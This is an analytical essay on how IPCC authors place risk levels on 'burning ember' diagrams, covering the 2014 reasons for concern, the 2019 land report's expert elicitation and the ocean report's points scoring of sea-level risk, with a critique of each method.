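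The rows on range loss come from an assessment of 48,786 species, and the rows on extinction risk come from one of 16,857. In many of these studies, "increased risk of extinction" means that a species would lose most of the area whose climate suits it, so a disease or drought could more easily wipe it out. It does not mean that the species will die out. The evidence for birds is weaker than it looks because the low end of the range hardly changes. The figures for plants and corals are much clearer because the ranges at the two temperatures do not overlap.

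The team also considered that when common species vanish from many places, farms and towns lose pollination, pest control and other services, even if no species becomes extinct. Other studies suggested that at about 3 °C some 10–20% of natural vegetation would be at severe risk of turning into a different kind of ecosystem. O'Neill and colleagues would have placed the red at 3 °C based on biodiversity alone.

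The economic evidence was thin. Most estimates put the damage at 0–3% of world output for a warming of 1.9–3.0 °C, which the report did not consider high. Above 3 °C there were too few studies to support any judgment. One estimated that the loss of happiness at 3.2 °C would be equivalent to losing about 12% of world output, and another estimated a loss of 6.1% at 5.4 °C. Because the economic risk never reached "high" in the literature, the report placed the red for the combined bar at 3.6 °C, a higher temperature than biodiversity alone would suggest.

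This last step is open to objection because the economic models have serious acknowledged gaps, including the loss of ecosystem services and most effects of extreme weather. Filling those gaps would probably raise the estimated damage, so a shortage of research moved the red up by 0.6 °C as if it were evidence of lower risk. It might be better to show the two lines of evidence as two bars, as the supplement to the 2017 paper does for RFC4.

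The decimal point in 3.6 °C is also misleading. In 2014 the chapter team measured warming from the 1986–2005 average and placed this red at "around 3 °C", deliberately using round numbers to show that the edges were approximate. The 2017 paper added 0.6 °C to express the figure relative to 1850–1900, and warned that the result could look too precise.

The chapter assigns high confidence to the finding that extensive biodiversity loss makes the risk high around that temperature. It describes the evidence on economic damages as limited, though the studies agreed that damages accelerate with warming. A reader who sees only "high confidence" beside the bar would not know that the rating covers biodiversity loss but not economic damages.

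No written rule fixes what share of species must be affected before a loss counts as "severe and widespread". The Fifth Assessment Report rated the risk as moderate at 23% of plants and high at 57%, and another team could have drawn the line at 40%. Still, critics can now find the studies, figures and reasoning behind the ratings and point out errors.

Other placements had weaker support. The team put the red for RFC1 about halfway between the yellow and the purple, although projections for Arctic sea ice and coral reefs also supported it. For RFC2, extreme weather, they used the changes in heat and rainfall expected by about 2035 as a benchmark, and took the warming at that date, about 1.6 °C. O'Neill and colleagues call this choice "somewhat subjective", because few studies had projected how more extreme heat would affect people.

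### What a colour asserts

Oppenheimer and colleagues chose the colours by weighing four criteria: magnitude, probability together with timing, persistence, and the ability to respond. Two risks with quite different probabilities can therefore have the same colour. They note that risk is often represented as probability multiplied by consequences, but the colours do not come from that calculation.

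At 4 °C, for example, both RFC4 and RFC5 are red. The red in RFC4 marks species losses that the studies project as the normal result of that much warming. The red in RFC5 largely marks several metres of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets. Working Group I had only low confidence that the threshold for losing nearly all of Greenland's ice lies above about 1 °C, and medium confidence that it lies below about 4 °C. A coastal planner would want to know that the red in RFC5 is a warning about something that may not happen, rather than a forecast like the red in RFC4.

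Mach and colleagues describe the same problem in the sector and region chapters, which graded their key risks on a separate scale from very low to very high. Each team had to decide, for instance, how the near-certain destruction of coral reefs in a small area compares with equally likely but small crop losses over a large area. Mach and colleagues conclude that levels "are not necessarily comparable across different regions and sectors".

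The confidence levels do not supply the missing probability. According to Mach and colleagues, high confidence in a key risk means that it meets several of the criteria and has several lines of robust evidence behind it, even if the hazard itself is improbable. The 2017 paper, however, mixed confidence with probability when it adjusted the range for RFC5's change to red to about 1.6–4.0 °C, because Working Group I had less confidence in the lower end of its ice-sheet estimate than in the upper end. The paper acknowledges that this "implicitly incorporates a quantification" of verbal confidence levels, against the IPCC's own guidance.

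Confidence ratings can also refer to different claims. The 2014 chapter gives high confidence that some unique and threatened systems are already at risk, while the 2017 paper gives only medium confidence to the temperature at which RFC1 turns yellow. Both can be right, because it is possible to be sure that a risk exists and much less sure how much warming it took to appear.

### The case for showing probability separately

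*Reframing climate change assessments around risk* (Weaver, Moss and colleagues, 2017) is about the United States' national climate assessment, but much of its argument applies to the embers. It calls for assessments to examine both the likelihood and the consequences of specific harms. Improbable disasters can dominate the total risk, and an assessment that concentrates on the best-understood outcomes will tend to miss them. The IPCC can call an outcome "unlikely" even when it has a 33% chance. Engineers who design for floods or nuclear accidents would consider 33% very high, and often plan for events with a chance of 1% or 0.1%.

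A colour that merges probability with severity doesn't show planners either one separately. Someone deciding whether to build a sea wall needs to know both how bad a flood could be and how likely it is, because rare catastrophic floods and frequent minor ones call for different measures.

IPCC authors have several answers. O'Neill and colleagues argue that defining the levels by several criteria lets a team combine different risks and kinds of evidence in one bar. They also say that they did judge the likelihood of each hazard when they placed the colours. In *Mapping the climate change challenge*, Hallegatte, Rogelj and colleagues point out that nobody can quantify all the uncertainties about future technology, policy and climate in a unique and objective way. Weaver and colleagues partly agree. They expect that precise probabilities for extreme outcomes will often be impossible, and recommend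 cautious assumptions in such cases.

Weaver and colleagues did not ask for exact probabilities, as these answers assume. A planner would learn more from a rough statement that an outcome is improbable but catastrophic than from the word "high". The better defence of the embers is that a bar such as RFC4 covers many different harms, so there is no single event whose probability anyone could state. But that is a reason to draw separate bars for specific risks, and each of those bars could include a likelihood as well.

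### Temperature is not the only thing that changes

The colours also depend on how exposed and vulnerable people will be, which the single temperature scale does not show. The underlying studies varied widely in their assumptions about future societies, and some made none. They generally counted only adaptation that people undertake without coordinated planning. Oppenheimer and colleagues drew a schematic ember with a second axis for exposure and vulnerability, and explained that the ordinary bars correspond to the middle of that axis.

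In 2017, O'Neill and colleagues tried the idea on hunger, using 40 scenarios from three studies. One of these, by Hasegawa and colleagues (2014), projects that under the highest emissions scenario 452 million people will be at risk of hunger in 2050 if societies develop well and 1,055 million if they develop badly, assuming no adaptation. On a middle path, going from the highest to the lowest emissions scenario reduces the number only from 604 to 558 million. The embers are meant to show only the risk that climate change adds, which at the same warming is 52 million people on the good path and 115 million on the bad one. Across the scenarios that O'Neill and colleagues used as a benchmark, the effect of climate change ranges from 12 million fewer people at risk to 151 million more. They decided that these numbers were too uncertain to assign colours to, and showed only how the risk changes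 relative to the benchmark.

The Fifth Assessment's Synthesis Report added three embers with scales other than temperature. One grades the speed of climate change, which was knowingly left out in 2001. As the world warms, the climate that suits a species moves across the land, and this ember is based on how fast it moves compared with how fast plants and animals can follow. Under high emissions in the second half of this century, it would move about 70 km per decade in flat country but only about 2.5 km in mountains, where a short climb brings cooler air. The risk becomes moderate when the climate starts to move faster than the slowest trees on flat land can. It becomes very high when the climate moves faster than the typical member of every group assessed, including carnivores and hoofed animals. This is probably the most precise rule for any ember in the report.

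The other two cover ocean acidification, where risk is high from a carbon dioxide concentration of about 500 parts per million, and sea level, where it is high at about one metre above the 1986–2005 average. The authors could not apply the written definition of yellow to sea level because coastal damage had grown mainly as more people and property became exposed. They based yellow on the attribution of the rise itself instead.

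### Carbon budgets and the Paris goal

The Synthesis Report also linked the five temperature embers to emissions, in a three-panel figure that Hallegatte and colleagues describe. The first panel shows the embers, the second relates warming to total carbon dioxide emissions since 1870, and the third relates that total to annual greenhouse gas emissions in 2050 and 2100. Warming rises roughly in line with total carbon dioxide emissions, so any limit on warming implies a carbon budget.

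A reader who wants to avoid the colours above 2 °C can follow that temperature to a budget of 2,670 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for an 84% chance of staying below it, 2,800 billion for 67%, or 3,140 billion for 50%. The two stricter budgets correspond to cutting annual emissions by 40–70% between 2010 and 2050. The reader can also start with emissions. A 50% cut by 2050 would lead to warming of 0.8–2.7 °C, with risks from undetectable to very high depending on the bar and on how strongly the climate responds. Without new policies, warming would be 3.8–5 °C.

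The figure gives the odds that a given level of emissions will keep warming within a certain temperature, but it shows the harm at that temperature only by colour. Even those odds are low by ordinary standards. Hallegatte and colleagues remark that flood protection and industrial safety rules aim for far higher chances of success.

Between 2013 and 2015, the governments in the UN climate convention reviewed their aim of keeping warming below 2 °C and held a structured dialogue with scientists on whether it was adequate. O'Neill and colleagues report that the embers, including the three new ones from the Synthesis Report, informed this dialogue, and that the dialogue contributed to the stronger goal of the Paris Agreement. According to *Framing and Context*, a background text on the IPCC's later report on 1.5 °C, the dialogue's findings fed into the draft decision adopted in Paris in December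 2015. The governments agreed to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C.

On the 2014 diagram, RFC1 and RFC2 are red at 2 °C but still between yellow and red at 1.5 °C. The case for the lower limit based on this difference depends on the two red levels placed with the least evidence, one roughly at a midpoint and the other by a benchmark year. The team also worked in steps of about one degree, which is coarse for choosing between limits half a degree apart. Hallegatte and colleagues warned that the Synthesis Report's figure contained too little information to compare 1.5 °C with 2 °C, because few scenarios at the time kept warming to 1.5 °C.

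Studies of coral reefs support limiting warming to 1.5 °C better than the colours do. One study cited by O'Neill and colleagues projects long-term degradation of about 95% of reefs at 1.5–2 °C if corals do not become more tolerant of heat, and finds that saving more than a tenth of reefs would probably require staying at 1.5 °C. As in 2001, governments were left to decide whether a tenth of the world's reefs was worth the extra cost. In Paris, governments also invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the impacts of 1.5 °C of warming and on the emissions pathways that would limit warming to that level.

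## The land report, 2019: expert elicitation in three rounds

Up to 2014, the authors who drew the embers agreed on the temperatures in meetings, and outsiders could not see how much they had disagreed beforehand. Critics included Michael Oppenheimer, the first-named author of the 2014 chapter. In a 2016 paper that Zommers and colleagues quote, he and two co-authors called the IPCC's use of expert judgment "application dependent, controversial and implemented differently across chapters and reports". One co-author, Roger Cooke, had devised his own method for questioning experts.

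IPCC authors adopted a formal procedure three years later, in the special report *Climate Change and Land*. Special reports cover one subject and come out between the full assessments. This one covered desertification, land degradation and food security, and its seventh chapter has embers for risks such as wildfire, soil erosion and unstable food supplies. The IPCC (2019) wanted to strengthen the "replicability of the method", so that another group following the same steps with the same evidence would place the colours at roughly the same temperatures.

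### Three ways to question experts

The land team combined two established methods, Delphi and the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, and named both in the caption of *Figure SPM.2* in the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers. Zommers and colleagues found that such methods are widely used in health research, where doctors often have to write guidelines before there are enough trials to settle the matter.

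In a Delphi exercise the experts never meet. Each one answers a questionnaire by post or online. The organisers send back an anonymous summary of the answers, and the experts can then change their own in another round. After the last round the organisers calculate the group's answer, for instance as a median. Senior experts have no extra influence on the others, because they don't know whose answer is whose. But the experts cannot question each other, so a misunderstanding may last through every round.

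The Sheffield method brings about six to ten experts together with a trained facilitator. Each expert privately describes an uncertain quantity as a probability distribution, a curve that shows how likely they think each value is. The facilitator shows the group everyone's answers and combines them into one curve, which the experts discuss and adjust until they agree. The experts can keep their own opinions because the facilitator asks them what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion.

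Cooke's Classical Model tests the experts with questions whose answers the organisers already know, such as last year's rainfall at a particular weather station. If an expert gives ranges that should contain the true value nine times out of ten, the organisers count how often they do. They also check how narrow the ranges are, because an expert can always be right by giving a uselessly wide range. Experts who score well on both counts get more weight in the final answer, and those who score badly may get almost none.

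| | Delphi | Sheffield | Classical Model | Land report, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts first answer privately | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Experts see a summary of the group's answers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Experts answer privately more than once | Yes | No | No | Yes, twice |
| Experts talk to each other | No | Yes | No | Yes, in the last round |
| Organisers test experts on known quantities | No | No | Yes | No |
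| Source of the final answer | Calculation | Discussion of a combined curve | Calculation, weighted by test scores | Discussion |

The table shows the standard version of each method, but organisers often modify them. The reviews that Zommers and colleagues consulted found no one method best for every purpose.

### The plan, the panel and the database

Before anyone gave a temperature, the land team wrote down the research question, the rules for choosing and recruiting experts, the material the experts would read, how it would collect their answers and how it would analyse them (Hurlbert, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2019, *Risk management and decision-making in relation to sustainable development Supplementary Material*). Writing the plan beforehand makes it harder for organisers to change the analysis once they have seen the answers, for instance by leaving out an expert whose temperatures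 look odd.

Eight land report authors from different chapters, regions and disciplines formed the panel, and the team also considered gender. Zommers and colleagues write that this diversity helped reduce the effect of individual bias. They cite a 1993 paper on strategic planning by top teams, which is weak support for a claim about scientists reading crop studies.

The team then reviewed over 300 journal articles and entered their findings in a shared database, so that all eight experts could work from the same evidence. The published tables have columns for what each study measured, the climate scenario, whether scientists had already attributed an impact to climate change, the expected impact at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4.5 °C of warming, and how far people could adapt. Many cells are empty because few studies report impacts at all of these warming levels.

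Some of the filled entries in the database need care. One study found that rice yields fell by 10% for each 1 °C rise in night-time temperature during the dry season. The compilers entered losses of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% at 1, 2, 3 and 4 °C of warming, and 50% at 4.5 °C. They treated a local night-time temperature as the global average and extended the result in a straight line. Nobody could have found such a step in 2001, because the authors kept no record of it. Publishing the database lets critics look for these problems but does not prevent them.

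The panel also needed to agree on what each colour meant. The definitions of moderate and very high risk stayed close to those of 2014, but high risk now meant widespread impacts on larger numbers of people or larger areas, with some potential to adapt or recover.

The experts turned these descriptions into numbers, drawing on criteria that other land report authors had used. In one example from Zommers and colleagues, a risk counted as moderate if it was likely to harm under 1 million people or to affect between 50 and 300 million hectares, the upper figure being nearly the size of India. The figure for people has no lower limit, so the experts had to rely on detection and attribution to separate moderate from undetectable risk. Zommers and colleagues concede that the report could have set out its metrics more clearly.

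### Two private rounds and a discussion

In the first round, each expert gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate of the temperature for every risk transition, and wrote down their reasons. An ember has three transitions, so each expert gave nine temperatures per ember and the panel gave 72. The organisers removed the names, combined the temperatures, plotted their spread, and sent the results to everyone.

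In the second round, the experts could revise their temperatures and their reasons. They typically went back to the literature on the transitions where they differed from their colleagues. The organisers again shared the results without names.

The third round was a group discussion. One expert presented an ember, explained where they would place the transitions, and cited the supporting studies. The panel then discussed each transition until it reached a consensus, while a facilitator made sure everyone considered differing views that had evidence behind them.

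According to Zommers and colleagues, the discussion helped the experts agree by giving them a better understanding of how to weigh very different kinds of study, such as crop models, economic models and observations of past impacts. It also led them to settle what counts as adaptation and where its limit lies, which narrowed the range for the transition to very high risk. An expert who counts food imports as adaptation will put that transition at a higher temperature than one who counts only what farmers can do in their own fields. Once the two adopt a common definition, their estimates move closer together, even if neither has learned anything new about the climate or farming.

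### The food-stability ember

Food supply is stable if people can get enough food from one season to the next without sudden shortages or price rises. The IPCC describes how extreme weather can disrupt this stability. A drought or heatwave destroys crops in a major exporting country, its government restricts exports, and prices rise steeply in countries that depend on imports. For example, one study in the database found that international rice prices surged after India and Vietnam restricted their exports. The risk therefore depends on trade policy as well as the weather.

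Zommers and colleagues plot the panel's judgments for this ember as probability curves, one set for each private round. Hurlbert and colleagues give the final temperatures:

| Transition | Change between the two private rounds | Final range after discussion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetectable to moderate | Range narrowed | 0.75–0.85 °C | High |
| Moderate to high | Little change | 0.9–1.4 °C | Medium |
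| High to very high | Range narrowed | 1.5–2.5 °C | Medium |

The range for moderate risk is only 0.1 °C wide, which looks too precise even though the evidence for it is comparatively direct. Prices and trade had already reacted to heatwaves and droughts, so the authors only had to decide how warm the world was when this became detectable. But Marbaix and colleagues report that by the Sixth Assessment, better data and methods had raised the IPCC's estimate of past warming by about 0.08 °C, and a correction of that size would move the whole range by nearly its own width.

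The panel disagreed more persistently about the temperature at which the risk becomes high. Seeing each other's figures and reasons did not bring the experts much closer, and they reached the final range of 0.9–1.4 °C only in the group discussion. Zommers and colleagues cite this case to show that elicitation does not always produce convergence. This makes the procedure more credible, because if the estimates had narrowed for every transition, readers might suspect that the experts were copying the average.

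The IPCC explains this transition with the projections of heat and heavy rain that O'Neill and colleagues had used to place the red for RFC2 at about 1.6 °C, the warming they expected by 2035. By about 2035, unusually hot days should be much more common than in 1961–1990. By the middle of the century, heavy rain that used to fall once in 20 years should fall about once every 14 years or more often in many areas. The land chapter puts high risk to food supply at around 1.4 °C, "possibly by 2035", and does not explain the difference from 1.6 °C. Its authors also concede that researchers have not done enough work on how climate change affects food stability.

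The world had warmed by about 1.0 °C at the time, so the ember showed the risk to food supplies already rising from moderate to high.

The evidence for very high risk is thinner. Of the 20 or so studies that the database lists under food stability, about a third concern the food price spikes of 2007–2011, and hardly any have an entry for 3 °C or more. These studies show how a bad harvest can become a crisis, but not how much warming would make such crises severe and hard to adapt to, so the panel had to estimate that largely by judgment. According to the chapter's text, very high risk may occur by 2.4 °C, while the range in the supplement ends at 2.5 °C.

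The final ember also doesn't show which transition the experts found hardest to agree on. Their private estimates for very high risk had moved closer together, while those for high risk had hardly changed. But the ember's range is wider for very high risk (1.0 °C) than for high risk (0.5 °C), with medium confidence in both, so a reader would probably guess that the experts had more trouble with very high risk.

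### Narrow ranges and high confidence

The experts also had to balance the width of each range against their confidence in it. Narrow ranges are more useful to governments. A government choosing between limits of 1.5 and 2 °C gains little from learning that food supplies reach very high risk somewhere between 1.5 and 2.5 °C. The panel could have given 1.9–2.1 °C instead, but the evidence would hardly have supported it, and the confidence level would have had to fall. It could also have given 1–4 °C with high confidence, but that would have been of very little use to governments. Zommers and colleagues write that the experts sought a compromise, making each range as narrow as they could while keeping confidence as high as possible.

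The published transitions with high confidence are mostly narrower than those with low confidence, although the reverse might be expected. Hurlbert and colleagues list thirty transitions across ten embers for land and food risks. The ten transitions with high confidence are on average about 0.4 °C wide, the 13 with medium confidence about 0.8 °C, and the seven with low confidence about 1.1 °C. For soil erosion, where there were few global studies, the panel placed the transition to very high risk at 4–6 °C and still had only low confidence in it.

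This is consistent with what Zommers and colleagues write, because the trade-off applies within a single transition, where the evidence is fixed. Evidence differs between transitions, so a panel can be confident in a narrow range where the evidence is good and have little confidence even in a wide range where it is poor. The ember for the nutritional quality of food probably shows the trade-off. The panel placed its transition to high risk at 1.9–2.2 °C, a range of only 0.3 °C, and had low confidence in it.

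A range and a confidence level are hard to interpret together, because the IPCC authors seem to use "confidence" in two senses. The chapter bases confidence on the amount and quality of the literature behind a judgment. In that sense, narrowing the range should not change the confidence, because the same studies support it. Accepting lower confidence for a narrower range only makes sense if confidence also reflects how likely the transition is to lie within the range, as with statistical intervals, where a 90% interval is wider than a 50% one. Confidence would then be close to a probability, which the IPCC's guidance says it is not.

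The Sheffield method elicits probability distributions, and the land team drew such curves from the experts' answers. But the final table gives only a minimum, a maximum and a confidence level for each transition, without the best estimates. If the team had published the range that contained, say, 80% of the final curve for every transition, readers could have compared the ranges directly, and the confidence level would only have had to describe the evidence.

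### How many people make a risk high?

The land report also has embers for different kinds of society, which the 2014 report recommended but did not include because there were too few studies. These embers use the Shared Socio-economic Pathways (SSPs), a set of standard storylines about future development. In SSP1, population growth is low, inequality falls and countries trade moderately. In SSP3, population growth is high, inequality is greater and countries restrict trade. The embers for both stop at 3 °C because warming in SSP1 never exceeds that.

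For these embers, the chapter gives some of the numbers behind the colours, so it is possible to check how consistently the panel graded them. One study, by Byers and colleagues (2018), estimates how many people would be exposed and vulnerable to changes in crop yields in 2050:

| Warming | SSP1: people | SSP1: food-security risk | SSP3: people | SSP3: food-security risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 2 million | Moderate | 20 million | Between moderate and high |
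| 2 °C | 24 million | Moderate | 178 million | High, starting to become very high |
| 3 °C | 118 million | Between moderate and high | 854 million | Very high |

There is no fixed number of people at which the risk becomes high. In SSP1, 24 million vulnerable people at 2 °C count as a moderate risk. In SSP3, which has a larger world population, 20 million at 1.5 °C are part of the chapter's evidence that "high risks already exist". If the panel had strictly applied its example of under 1 million people for moderate risk, even the 2 million in SSP1 at 1.5 °C would have been too many.

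These choices are defensible. People who are exposed and vulnerable may not all come to harm, so the figures do not measure exactly the same thing as the panel's example. The panel also considered other evidence, such as a study in which food prices rise by up to 20% in SSP3 but only up to 5% in SSP1. The same number of people at risk is also a worse problem in a poor and unequal society, which has fewer ways to help them. These are good reasons, but they mean the experts used the numerical thresholds as a guide rather than as strict rules.

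Byers and colleagues estimate that in SSP3, 783 million people in drylands, or 20% of the population there, would be vulnerable to water stress at 1.5 °C of warming, and 919 million, or 24%, at 3 °C. In the desertification embers, the panel graded the SSP3 risk as high at 1.5 °C and very high from 2.8 °C, although the number of vulnerable people rises by only about a sixth. In SSP1 the share stays at 2–3% and the risk never becomes high. On these estimates, the kind of society matters far more than the warming. For water, the chapter likewise expects social and economic changes to have more influence than changes in climate.

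### How good was the procedure?

The land team visibly improved on earlier reports. Previously, the first person to name a temperature in a meeting could influence all the others, a bias psychologists call anchoring. A senior or forceful colleague could do the same. In the land report, each expert had to give a figure and reasons before seeing anyone else's, and the facilitator kept any one person from dominating the discussion. Zommers and colleagues say only that these features "may have reduced" bias. Eight of the article's twenty authors helped develop the procedure, so the article is not an independent assessment of it.

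Some anchoring probably remained. The plot of the group's answers after the first round gave everyone a middle value to move towards. Zommers and colleagues mention that people can also anchor on their own first answer, so an expert who had just placed the transition to moderate risk may have judged the next two by their distance from it. The database entry for food nutrition in the 2018 report on 1.5 °C lists the risk as yellow at 0.87 °C, so the experts' evidence for that ember included an earlier IPCC panel's judgment.

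The panel had only eight members, all from the report's own author team. This was practical because IPCC drafts are confidential, money and meeting time are short, and the authors already knew the literature. But people who have spent years writing a report together may share assumptions that an outsider would question. The panel was also unlikely to discuss studies that none of its members knew or that they had already dismissed. Zommers and colleagues recommend more diverse panels, with an independent moderator who is neither a chapter author nor a panel member.

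The IPCC could also have tested its experts on factual questions with known answers, as in the Classical Model. No observation could show that the risk to food supplies became high at exactly 1.2 °C, because "high" depends partly on how the panel defines it. But organisers could have asked each expert how far wheat yields fell in a past drought, or how much food prices rose after it, and compared the answers with the records. To estimate crop losses at 2 °C, they could then have given more weight to the experts who did best on these questions, and left the choice of colour to a separate step. Separating the steps would also have shown how much of the disagreement about high risk was about facts and how much was about definitions.

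Without such a test, the only sign of success is that the experts agreed, and agreement is a poor guide to accuracy. All eight read the same database, so if its studies underestimate a risk, the experts will probably all do the same. Zommers and colleagues cite a 2011 paper by Bolger and others whose title asks whether Delphi makes forecasts more accurate or merely produces consensus. Zommers and colleagues do not discuss this question, although it bears directly on the land report.

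The order of the rounds made the problem slightly worse. The experts finished with an open discussion in which they had to reach a consensus, and they gave no private estimates afterwards. The food regulator Food Standards Australia New Zealand (2024) describes a protocol called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which experts first work alone, then discuss an anonymous summary of their answers, and only then make their final estimates, which the organisers combine. An expert whom the discussion has not persuaded can therefore still give a different figure. For the transition of food supplies to high risk, where the private estimates had not converged, a last private round would have shown whether the experts had come to agree or had only stopped arguing.

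The IPCC's stated aim was replicability. The simplest test would be to give a second panel the same database and definitions, but Zommers and colleagues do not describe such a test. They suggest that future authors combine the private rounds with a scoring system like that of the IPCC's 2019 ocean report, which added up points for each part of a risk. Author teams for the Sixth Assessment Report later used versions of the land protocol, but for other risks, so their results do not show whether a second panel would have agreed with the first.

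Hurlbert and colleagues published tables listing the studies the panel read and its final temperatures, but the tables omit the experts' individual estimates and the reasons they wrote down in the private rounds. Marbaix and colleagues warn that readers may not be able to find the detailed reasons for a transition without a fuller record of the elicitation than the published reports provide. A critic can check whether the database describes a rice study correctly, but cannot see why any of the eight experts chose 1.4 °C over 1.8 °C.

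## The ocean report, 2019: a points system for sea-level risk

In the same year as the land report, other IPCC authors tried a different way of making embers traceable in the sea-level chapter of the *Special Report on the Ocean and Cryosphere in a Changing Climate* (the cryosphere is the frozen part of the Earth). *Sea Level Rise and Implications for Low-Lying Islands, Coasts and Communities* (Oppenheimer, Glavovic and colleagues, 2019) splits coastal risk into parts, gives each part points, and turns the total into a colour, rather than relying on a panel questioned in rounds. Michael Oppenheimer, one of the chapter's two leaders, had criticised the IPCC's use of expert judgment in 2016.

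### Four kinds of coast, three sea levels

The team chose four kinds of place and scored each one from real examples that researchers had already studied:

- resource-rich coastal cities: New York, Rotterdam and Shanghai;
- urban atoll islands, low islands of coral sand and rubble: the capital islands of the Maldives, Kiribati and Tuvalu;
- large tropical agricultural deltas: the Mekong and the Ganges–Brahmaputra–Meghna;
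- Arctic communities: five small Indigenous settlements in Russia, Alaska and Canada.

The Arctic examples leave out coasts where the land is still rising quickly after the last ice age, because the sea there may fall relative to the land.

The authors judged the risk in 2100 at three rises in global mean sea level above the 1986–2005 average. The first, 43 cm, is the mean projection for a pathway with low emissions. The second, 84 cm, is the mean for a pathway with very high emissions, and the third, 110 cm, is the upper end of that pathway's likely range. According to the caption of the IPCC's *Figure SPM.5*, there were too few studies of these places to assess the pathways in between.

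Local sea-level rise differs from the global mean. For a global rise of 43 cm, the projections give 55 cm for New York and 33 cm for the Ganges–Brahmaputra delta. The authors scored each place against its local rise but plotted the embers against the global rise. The projections omit land sinking caused by pumping out groundwater, oil or gas. This sinking matters a great deal in deltas and megacities but is hard to predict. The authors also left out changes in storms, which they wrote "would imply much larger risk than assessed here".

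### How the points work

Five of the nine measures add points for risk. Two cover exposure and vulnerability: the density of people, buildings and infrastructure, and the damage to reefs, mangroves, dunes or sea ice that shelter the coast. Three cover hazards: flooding, erosion, and salt entering groundwater, soil and rivers. The other four are responses, which subtract points: hard defences such as sea walls, the restoration of natural buffers, planned relocation over short distances, and steps to stop the land sinking.

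The ocean report gives each of the five risk measures a present-day score from 0 points (undetectable) to 6 (very high). It then adds points for sea-level rise of 43 cm, 84 cm and 110 cm in turn. At each level, a measure gains 1 point if the rise makes it slightly worse, 2 if the change is substantial and 3 if it is very substantial. One measure can therefore reach 6 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 15 points, and all five together can reach 75.

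The authors divided the range from 0 to 75 into eight equal steps, which gives nine grades:

| Grade | Total points |
|---|---|
| Undetectable | 0 |
| Undetectable to moderate | 9–10 |
| Moderate | 18–19 |
| Moderate to high | 28–29 |
| High | 37–38 |
| High to very high | 46–47 |
| Very high | 56–57 |
| Very high to extremely high | 65–66 |
| Extremely high | 75 |

The authors added a new level, "extremely high", shown in purple-black, because the risk to a coast already at very high risk can still increase as the sea rises. None of their totals came close to that level.

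The ocean report scores every place twice at each sea level. Under "no-to-moderate response", people do about as much as they do today. Under "maximum potential response", they do everything that is technically possible, with few financial, social or political obstacles. Each kind of place therefore has two embers side by side. Marbaix and colleagues note that no earlier assessment of this type had separated two levels of response.

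### The atoll islands, point by point

These are the scores for the urban atoll islands at the two lower sea levels. Measures against sinking land were not scored for these islands.

| Measure | Today | 43 cm, no-to-moderate | 43 cm, maximum | 84 cm, no-to-moderate | 84 cm, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of people and buildings | 5 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Damaged reefs, mangroves and beaches | 5 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
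| Flooding | 5 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Erosion | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Salt in water and soil | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Hard defences | −2 | −2 | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| Restored ecosystems | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Relocation | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −6 |
| **Total** | **18** | **29** | **22** | **41** | **34** |
| **Grade** | Moderate | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | High to very high | High |

Oppenheimer and colleagues give a reason for every score. Flooding gets 5 points today because extreme seas already cover large parts of the islands, wreck roads and airstrips, and spoil the groundwater. Hard defences reduce the score by only 2 points, although they would have reduced it by 4 if Malé, the walled capital of the Maldives, had been scored on its own. In South Tarawa, the capital of Kiribati, most of the sea walls are handmade and poorly designed.

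At 43 cm of sea-level rise, a maximum response combines better sea walls, restored reefs and mangroves, and moving the first rows of buildings away from the shore. At 84 cm, restoration no longer helps, because corals struggle to grow as fast as the sea rises and mangroves lose their habitat. Higher walls bring no further benefit, since water also seeps up through the porous ground. Only relocation still gains points, and at that level it means moving people to neighbouring islands or to artificially raised ones, such as Hulhumalé in the Maldives.

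At 110 cm, a maximum response lowers the total from 53 to 43, and the grade from "very high" to "high to very high". Relocation accounts for 9 of those 10 points. Without it, the total would be 52 and the grade would still be "very high". The IPCC writes "response" instead of "adaptation" in the figure because not everyone would call retreat adaptation. A planner may reasonably see fewer people in the path of the sea as lower risk, but none of the nine measures counts the loss of a home or a community.

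### What the pairs of embers show

| Total points: no-to-moderate → maximum response | Today | 43 cm | 84 cm | 110 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource-rich coastal cities | 6 | 13 → 6 | 22 → 7 | 27 → 12 |
| Urban atoll islands | 18 | 29 → 22 | 41 → 34 | 53 → 43 |
| Large tropical agricultural deltas | 12 | 18 → 14 | 26 → 19 | 33 → 27 |
| Arctic communities | 18 | 26 → 23 | 36 → 30 | 40 → 35 |

The cities gain most from a strong response, and the Arctic settlements gain least, because nobody can restore lost sea ice and thawing ground weakens sea walls. Outside the cities, the risk total is higher with 84 cm of sea-level rise and the strongest possible response than with 43 cm and little more than today's response, though in the deltas the gap is only one point. A single ember for each place could not have shown how protecting the coast compares with limiting the rise.

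Zommers and colleagues say the scoring and the detailed supplement explaining it made the assessment more transparent and standardised. A sceptic can look up why erosion on the atolls gets 4 points, argue for 3, and work out what would change. Readers can also check the sums, which they could not do with the 2001 diagram because it had no scores to add up. Most of the printed totals for the deltas are one point higher than the sum of the scores beside them, and one is two points higher. These differences may come from rounding and do not affect the grades.

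### Problems with adding

Because the points are added together, low scores can offset a severe one. In 2014 a risk could be red if it was high on a single criterion. Under the points system, flooding can contribute at most 15 points, so a city that floods catastrophically but has no other problem would be rated moderate.

Adding the points also fits poorly with the IPCC's own account of risk, in which a hazard does no harm unless something vulnerable is in its way. An empty coast would get no points for people and buildings but could still get 60 from the other four measures, which counts as very high risk. Multiplying hazard by exposure would avoid this, but it would require a score of 4 to mean exactly twice as much as a score of 2, and the judgments are too rough for that.

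The ocean report weights its five risk measures equally, so the balance between hazards and other factors depends on how the measures are divided. Three of the five are hazards, which can therefore supply 45 of the 75 points. If the report had counted erosion as part of flooding and split buildings from people, exposure and vulnerability could have supplied most of the points instead.

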